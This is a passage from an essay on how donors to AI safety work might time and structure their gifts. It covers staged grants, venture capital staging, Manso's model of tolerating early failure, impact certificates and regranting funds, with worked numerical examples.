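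Manifund also argues that organizations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and that few donors have quickly scaled from small donations to huge ones and done it well. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on Manifund's reply, objected that saved money would arrive too late, because by then people would either have lost control or be succeeding with plenty of funding.

Another commenter attributed the disagreement to the two sides' different goals. MacAskill believes that even if humanity survives, some futures would be vastly better than others, so money could still matter a great deal during and after the transition. Someone concerned mainly with preventing a catastrophe has more reason to spend before it could happen.

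MacAskill and Manifund agree more about young organizations than the percentages suggest. MacAskill thinks the best option will often be to spend now in ways that help donors give more effectively later. Manifund thinks much ordinary giving already does this, because it creates organizations and shows what works. Both could count a gift that lets a young group test its research plan as this kind of spending, but MacAskill might not count another year of funding for a well-understood fallback.

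MacAskill concedes that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, such as the one with $100,000. One likely reason is that a billionaire who gives quickly may run out of excellent projects, while a small donor needs to find only one. He also worries that the whole argument for waiting may fail if expanding philanthropy depends on real-world learning that must happen in sequence and that AI cannot speed up.

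A track record is partly that kind of learning. Suppose a donor wants to know whether a safety group's test still catches dangerous behavior after two years of use. More AI researchers could run more tests next week, but they couldn't shorten the two years, so if nobody starts until 2029, the answer won't come until 2031.

### Whether AI speeds up track records

AI tools could help a safety group write code, run experiments and draft papers much faster. If the group could produce its first year of results in six months, a donor could wait half as long. In the original example, waiting would be worthwhile even if delay reduced a gift's value by 37% per year, compared with 20% without the speedup.

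The same tools could also make results go out of date sooner. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of research on today's language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. If AI systems change faster than expected, a safety method could become irrelevant within months of publication. And if AI helps weak groups produce convincing papers, a good record will reveal less about the people behind it. These effects can cancel much of the benefit of faster results:

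| Time needed and quality of the record | Yearly loss from delay at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| One year, as in the original example | 20% |
| Six months, equally informative | 37% |
| Six months, with a one-in-five chance of becoming irrelevant | 29% |
| Six months, with 50% of weak groups having good records instead of 30% | 23% |
| Six months, with an even chance of becoming irrelevant | 15% |

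The answer probably depends on the type of work. A group that studies existing AI models may produce results faster, but those results may also go out of date faster. A group that trains researchers still has to wait for them to find jobs and do something useful. A policy group still has to wait for legislators to vote, even if AI helps it draft bills faster.

A donor may learn more about a technical group from a short, recent record than from a long one. A team that repeated its experiment within weeks of a new model's release has shown that it can keep up with new models. Cheaper research may also let a team produce a first result with less money, which would weaken the argument that it needs a large early gift to survive. A donor could ask a young group what it could finish in three months with its existing tools, then wait three months to see the result.

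## Giving in stages and paying for results

A donor who asks a young group what it could finish in three months can also pay for those three months. The donor then learns something about the group without risking the whole $100,000, and the group doesn't have to live on its savings while it does the work. Venture capital firms fund start-ups in stages like this. Some donors have tried paying for charitable work only after it succeeded, and others let people who already know the group make the early decision.

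### A small gift now and the rest later

In a staged grant, the donor pays for a first piece of work, looks at the results, then gives the rest of the money to the same group or to the fallback. Suppose the donor in the original example gives the young group $20,000 now and holds back $80,000 for a year. If $20,000 is enough for the group to stay open and produce the usual track record, the first part does 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units of good and the second does 0.8 × 3.775 = 3.02. The total is 3.62 units, compared with 3 from giving everything now.

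Holding back the whole gift would yield 3.775 units, but only if the group were certain to survive without help. If its chance of survival is below about 88%, the staged gift does more good:

| Good lost through a year's delay | Give everything now | Give 20% now | Chance of unaided survival above which pure waiting beats staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3.62 | 88% |
| 10% | 3 | 3.32 | 93% |
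| 20% | 3 | 3.02 | over 99% |
| 25% | 3 | 2.87 | never |

Giving in stages protects the donor if the group closes, but it doesn't prevent most of the loss from delay, because 80% of the money still arrives late. As before, the donor should give everything now if delaying a gift by a year destroys more than about 20% of its value.

The first part also has to be big enough to keep the young group open. The group has four founders, so $20,000 is $5,000 each. If the group spends the money, closes and leaves nothing behind, the donor gives the other $80,000 to the fallback and does 2 units of good, instead of the 2.5 from giving the fallback everything at the start. With no loss from delay, the staged gift beats giving the group everything now only if the first part has at least a 62% chance of keeping it open.

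If the group needs $60,000 to get through the year, the donor can pay that first and hold back $40,000. That yields 3.31 units, still better than 3. Five donors could also give $20,000 each.

A small first gift may keep the group open but produce a less informative track record. If 60% of strong groups and 40% of weak ones do well with so little money, the staged gift yields 3.12 units, or 2.87 with a 10% loss from delay. The donor would then do better to give everything now.

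Giving in stages can also make it worthwhile to try a group that doesn't merit a full gift. If the young group has only a 20% chance of being strong, giving it all the money is worth less than the fallback's 2.5 units. But giving it 20% of the money first and deciding on the rest a year later is worth 2.88 units.

### How venture capital firms use stages

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a more extreme example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project would be worth $890 more than it costs, on average. An investor should therefore pay up to $89 for the test, even though the project is a bad investment without it.

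Investors need such tests because their first impressions predict so little. At one successful venture capital firm, the scores partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. The figure covers only companies the firm chose to fund, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless companies than at ranking the ones they funded. Across American venture capital from 1985 to 2009, about 55% of start-ups lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all returns.

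Among companies that started between 1986 and 1997, 75% of those with venture backing had shut down by 2007, compared with 66% of similar companies without it. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as the entire venture-backed group had at the start, while the surviving companies without venture backing employed two-thirds as many as their entire group had. We would expect this pattern if investors close weak companies and expand strong ones. It doesn't show that staging caused the difference, since venture capital firms also pick companies with more room to grow.

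Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored firms more often in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending. By that standard, a young AI safety group is an obvious candidate for funding in stages, because its main asset is an untested research plan. However, the finding describes what investors do, and a donor can't replace a group's director or sell a share of it, as an investor sometimes can with a firm.

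Good investors use each payment to resolve a particular doubt, such as whether a technology works or whether anyone will buy it. If a donor doubts that a group's test can detect deception in AI models, the first payment could fund trying it on three models that someone else has trained to deceive. Paying for a year of research instead might produce two papers without showing whether the test works.

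The donor must also be willing to stop funding a project. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that some of the best venture capital firms abandon projects most often, while large companies struggle to abandon them, partly because managers' careers depend on the projects. Venture capital firms often bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider looks at the company. A donor who has become friends with the founders could likewise ask another researcher to read the results before paying the second part of the grant.

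### Reviewing old grants when people reapply

Charitable funders often give in stages without a formal plan, by making one grant and looking at what it produced when the grantee asks for another. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way. One of its managers said the fund had too little time for regular follow-ups, and he expected to evaluate past grants in detail when the same people applied again. He thought he would evaluate them better then, because a decision would depend on it.

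These reviews take little work, but they miss everyone who doesn't reapply. Some of those people have given up and others have found a larger funder, so the fund learns least about its worst and best grants. The fund could ask every grantee for a one-page report after a year, whether or not they want more money.

The writer Scott Alexander runs a small grants program through his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). In 2021 it helped a reader begin policy work in Australia, which grew into the AI safety group Good Ancestors. According to *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), the group got the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. Alexander then gave the group another $65,000 (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). This grant came four years after the first round, so a donor who waited for the declaration would have waited a long time.

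Alexander also noticed that many of his most successful grants succeeded quickly, or at least soon showed promise. If that is generally true, a donor can learn a lot from a first stage of six months. But Alexander relied heavily on grantees' own reports, and he found it hard to tell whether the scientific projects had led to anything useful. A grantee who can quickly point to a new law will look better in such a review than one who spends three years on a difficult theorem.

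### Why a first failure shouldn't always end the funding

A group that expects to lose its funding after one bad year will choose safer work. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, analyzed this with a model in which someone works for two periods and can use a familiar method or try a new one. Trying the new method is worthwhile if:

Chance that the new method succeeds ≥ p − p(q − p) / (1 + q − p)

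Here p is the familiar method's chance of success, and q is the new method's chance in the second period if it succeeded in the first. After a failure, the person returns to the familiar method.

Suppose the familiar method works 50% of the time, and the new one would work 80% of the time after a first success. The new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 38.5%. At 40%, a group that tries it can expect 1.02 successes over two years, compared with 1 from repeating the familiar method.

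Now suppose the donor withdraws after any first-year failure. The group can expect 0.72 successes from the new method and 0.75 from the familiar one, so it chooses the familiar one. The donor wanted to find out whether the new method works, but the group won't try it because of the rule for continuing the grant.

Manso concluded that the best way to encourage new ideas is to tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and to pay well for long-term success. People also need quick feedback and a lasting commitment. He cites research by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and himself showing that scientists do more creative work when funders tolerate early failure and wait longer to judge results. In a laboratory experiment, he and Ederer found that paying people this way encouraged innovation. But Manso's model doesn't justify unconditional support, because the threat of losing money also discourages people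 from doing no work.

A donor can follow this advice and still give in stages by deciding in advance which kinds of failure would end the funding. If the group runs a careful experiment, finds that its method doesn't work and publishes the result, the donor might fund its next idea. If the group never runs the experiment, or hides the result, the donor can stop.

A closing payment also makes failure less frightening. The donor could promise the group another $5,000 if the grant ends after the first stage, to help its staff while they look for jobs. In the staged example, the donor would pay this in 55% of cases. Even if the payment did no other good, it would lower the expected total only from about 3.62 units to 3.55.

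### The costs of short grants

Each stage takes time from the people doing the work. Suppose an application and a report together take one person three weeks. A four-person group works about 200 person-weeks a year, so one renewal a year takes 1.5% of its time, while a renewal every three months takes 6%. If three funders each want their own application and report, the time triples.

Repeated reviews also tire reviewers. In late 2023, Manifund started a small fund for projects to help users of Manifold, a prediction market site, and evaluators assessed the projects every month. Manifund (2024) reported that the projects' creators found the comments useful, but that fewer evaluators took part each month and the last round finished a month late. A donor who promises quarterly reviews and then loses interest leaves the group worse off than one who promises a single review and does it.

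Short grants also make it harder to hire. An engineer with a secure job may not leave it for one with six months of funding, and the people with the best alternatives are the most likely to refuse. The donor may then see a poor record and blame the founders, when the short grant kept them from hiring the person they needed. There is little direct evidence on hiring by non-profits, but the danger of repeated fundraising is well known in venture capital.

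Venture investors use the term "financing risk" for the chance that a sound company can't raise its next round because money has become scarce. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this risk does the most harm to experimental companies, which have to raise money many times. A company can protect itself by raising more at each stage, but its investors then have less opportunity to stop funding it early. AI safety groups face the same risk. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, anyone counting on it for a second grant had to find another funder.

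A donor with strict reviews will also drop many strong groups because of bad luck. In the original example, 80% of strong groups have a good record after a year. If the donor stops funding a group after any poor year, and each year's record is independent, only 51% of strong groups keep their funding through three reviews. A donor who judges the three years together would keep more of them.

People who expect to be judged often also prefer work that shows results soon. Manso cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would turn down a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. A safety group with a review in three months has a similar reason to publish a minor evaluation of a new model and put off work on a problem that will take two years.

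A donor can avoid much of this by making the first stage long enough to answer one important question and deciding on the second stage before the group's money runs out. A group with nine months of funding might get its answer after six. The donor can also set aside the remaining $80,000 and tell the group in writing the conditions for receiving it, so the founders know the money exists when they make a job offer.

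### Paying for work that has already succeeded

With retroactive funding, the donor waits for results while someone else pays for the early work. Manifund and Astral Codex Ten have tested a version called an impact market. A funder announces what kind of results it will pay for. People with projects then sell investors shares in any future payment, called impact certificates, and use the money to do the work. Later the funder judges the results and buys the certificates of projects that did well, so early investors profit if they chose better than the funder would have.

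In the first trial, in 2023, the funder promised at least $20,000 for forecasting-related projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued the results and the organizers paid about $31,000 (Astral Codex Ten, *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*). Some of that went to founders who had kept shares in their own projects, so the investors as a group lost money.

Only three of the 18 projects made a profit for their investors. One investor had paid $300 for all the shares in a teacher's plan to run workshops on reasoning and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected ten students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500, 25 times what the investor had paid. The whole payment went to the investor because the teacher had kept no shares.

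The investors often misjudged what the funder wanted. They put the most money, $8,000, into a project to subsidize prediction markets that the judges thought added little. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site based on forecasts, because its creator had asked for a valuation of $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges said they would have valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most valuable project in the trial.

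The judges also had to value an unfinished project, an attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One recommended paying $50,000, but the other four were doubtful, and the median was $1,000. Alexander thought this defeated the purpose, since the judges were predicting the project's success when the plan had been to pay for it afterwards. He offered the founder and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later, depending on how the project turned out.

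### Why investors need a buyer they can trust

Investors in a risky project need a large payment when it succeeds, to make up for the failures. If they put $100,000 into each of many young groups and 30% succeed, they need about $333,000 for every success to break even. At that rate, a donor with $100,000 to spend on results can cover only about $30,000 of early spending on such groups. If the investors think there is only an even chance that the donor will pay, they need about $667,000 for every success.

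Alexander wrote that he would feel cheated if he paid investors much more than they had put in. Most buyers would probably feel the same, but a buyer who only refunds what investors spent on successful projects gives them a reason to back safe projects and avoid risky ones.

The second trial had larger buyers but less certainty about what they would pay. In 2024, after Alexander had given $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, applicants he had turned down could sell certificates. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of the rejected projects. Manifund (2024) listed five later buyers, including the next round of Alexander's grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which together gave away $5 million to $33 million a year. It said the buyers would award prizes a year later.

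The buyers had agreed to treat a finished project like a new application that was certain to succeed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander admitted that this standard was "meaningless/underspecified", because the judges would see a track record that no new applicant has. When he announced his grants in late 2025, he wrote that he hadn't yet dealt with the certificates. Anyone who bought certificates in 2024 because the Long-Term Future Fund was interested has since lost that buyer, however well the project did.

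Manifund concluded in 2024 that it hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. The best projects in its fund for Manifold users had raised nothing from investors beforehand, so a simple prize would have worked as well. Two years later, in *What happened to impact markets*, Austin Chen of Manifund wrote that small tests hadn't shown the method's worth because the complications were too burdensome at that scale. Nobody signed up for a session he offered on the subject at a conference this year. He still thinks impact markets are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale.

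A much larger promise to pay for results has worked for vaccines. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price paid for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided the vaccines met a set standard. By 2020, three had qualified. The funders had the money and had said exactly what they would pay for, and manufacturers could finance themselves in the meantime. A new safety group usually can't finance itself while it waits to be paid, and it would be hard to write a standard that only useful safety research could meet.

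Paying only for good results can also encourage investors to back projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. On average it does 5 units of harm, but investors may still back it because they profit if it goes well and aren't charged for the harm if it goes badly. *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* noted that AI safety projects were especially risky in this way. The organizers planned to screen out projects that could do severe harm and to encourage buyers to refuse any that had looked dangerous at the start, even if they turned out well.

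Chen suggests that founders could get many of the same benefits by setting up an ordinary company. Small funders would buy shares early, and a large funder would later buy shares at a higher price or pay the company a prize. The law on shares is well established. But many of the field's best-known groups are non-profits, and some work, such as criticizing AI companies, may never attract a customer.

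*We need unhobbled donors* proposes refunds, which are simpler still. In one version, suggested by a reader of Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), a small funder that gives a group $50,000 gets that amount back out of the larger grant if Coefficient Giving later gives the group $500,000. This would encourage small funders to back groups they expect Coefficient to like, which they now have a reason to avoid. But a refund without a profit doesn't cover the grants that fail. If 30% of the groups succeed, the small funder gets back 30% of its money on average and has to raise the rest again.

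### Letting someone else make the early decision

A donor can also draw on better judgment now, for example by giving through Manifund's regrantors. Manifund began regranting in 2023, partly because it had little other work during the six-month wait for the first impact market's results. By 2024 it was giving six AI safety specialists about $1.6 million to allocate.

Manifund's best-known example is its early grant to Timaeus. Manifund treated the group like a start-up and credited it with 20% of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving later gave to Resolution. That share, $32 million, is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023. By this calculation, the first $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget of $5.2 million to date. But the 20% is a guess, and at 2% the figure falls to about $760,000. The calculation also measures success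 by how much a later funder gave, so it can't show whether the research was worth the money.

Very small budgets cause the same trouble as a first stage that is too small. In 2024 Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest in certificates. Manifund found that the volunteers' comments helped applicants and other donors, but that most projects needed more than $500 and the volunteers had trouble coordinating. A donor who wants to split $100,000 among several regrantors should check that each share could pay for something on its own.

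Some funds can see results that a group can't publish. Lightcone Commons, which is open to anyone giving at least $100,000 a year, expected to handle about $20 million in its first round. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, participants must keep applicants' information confidential, and donors can choose whose evaluations to follow. A policy group could therefore describe its private meetings to an evaluator, who may know which officials to ask about them.

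The evaluators get 2% of what they recommend and the platform takes 3%, so the fees on a $100,000 gift total $5,000. If the donor would pick the better of two groups 60% of the time, and the other group would waste the money, an evaluator has to be right just over 63% of the time to justify the fees. Waiting a year for the same improvement would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the gift's value by less than about 5%.

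Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months, so a group that fails to convince the evaluators can return soon with more results. Its founder also intends to drop a rule used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund that applicants must win a small early grant before they can enter the main round. That should help new groups whose founders don't know the people who make such grants.

Smaller donors can use a pooled fund. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, or about $690 each. Longview's staff choose the grants and can sometimes act within days. A gift of that size is too small to justify investigating a young group, or to pay for a useful first stage alone.

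Donors who delegate to a fund give up most of what they would have learned themselves and take on the fund's blind spots. A fund that has never refused a second grant is probably not learning much from the first, so donors can ask how many young groups it backed two years ago, how many got a second grant, and why the others didn't.
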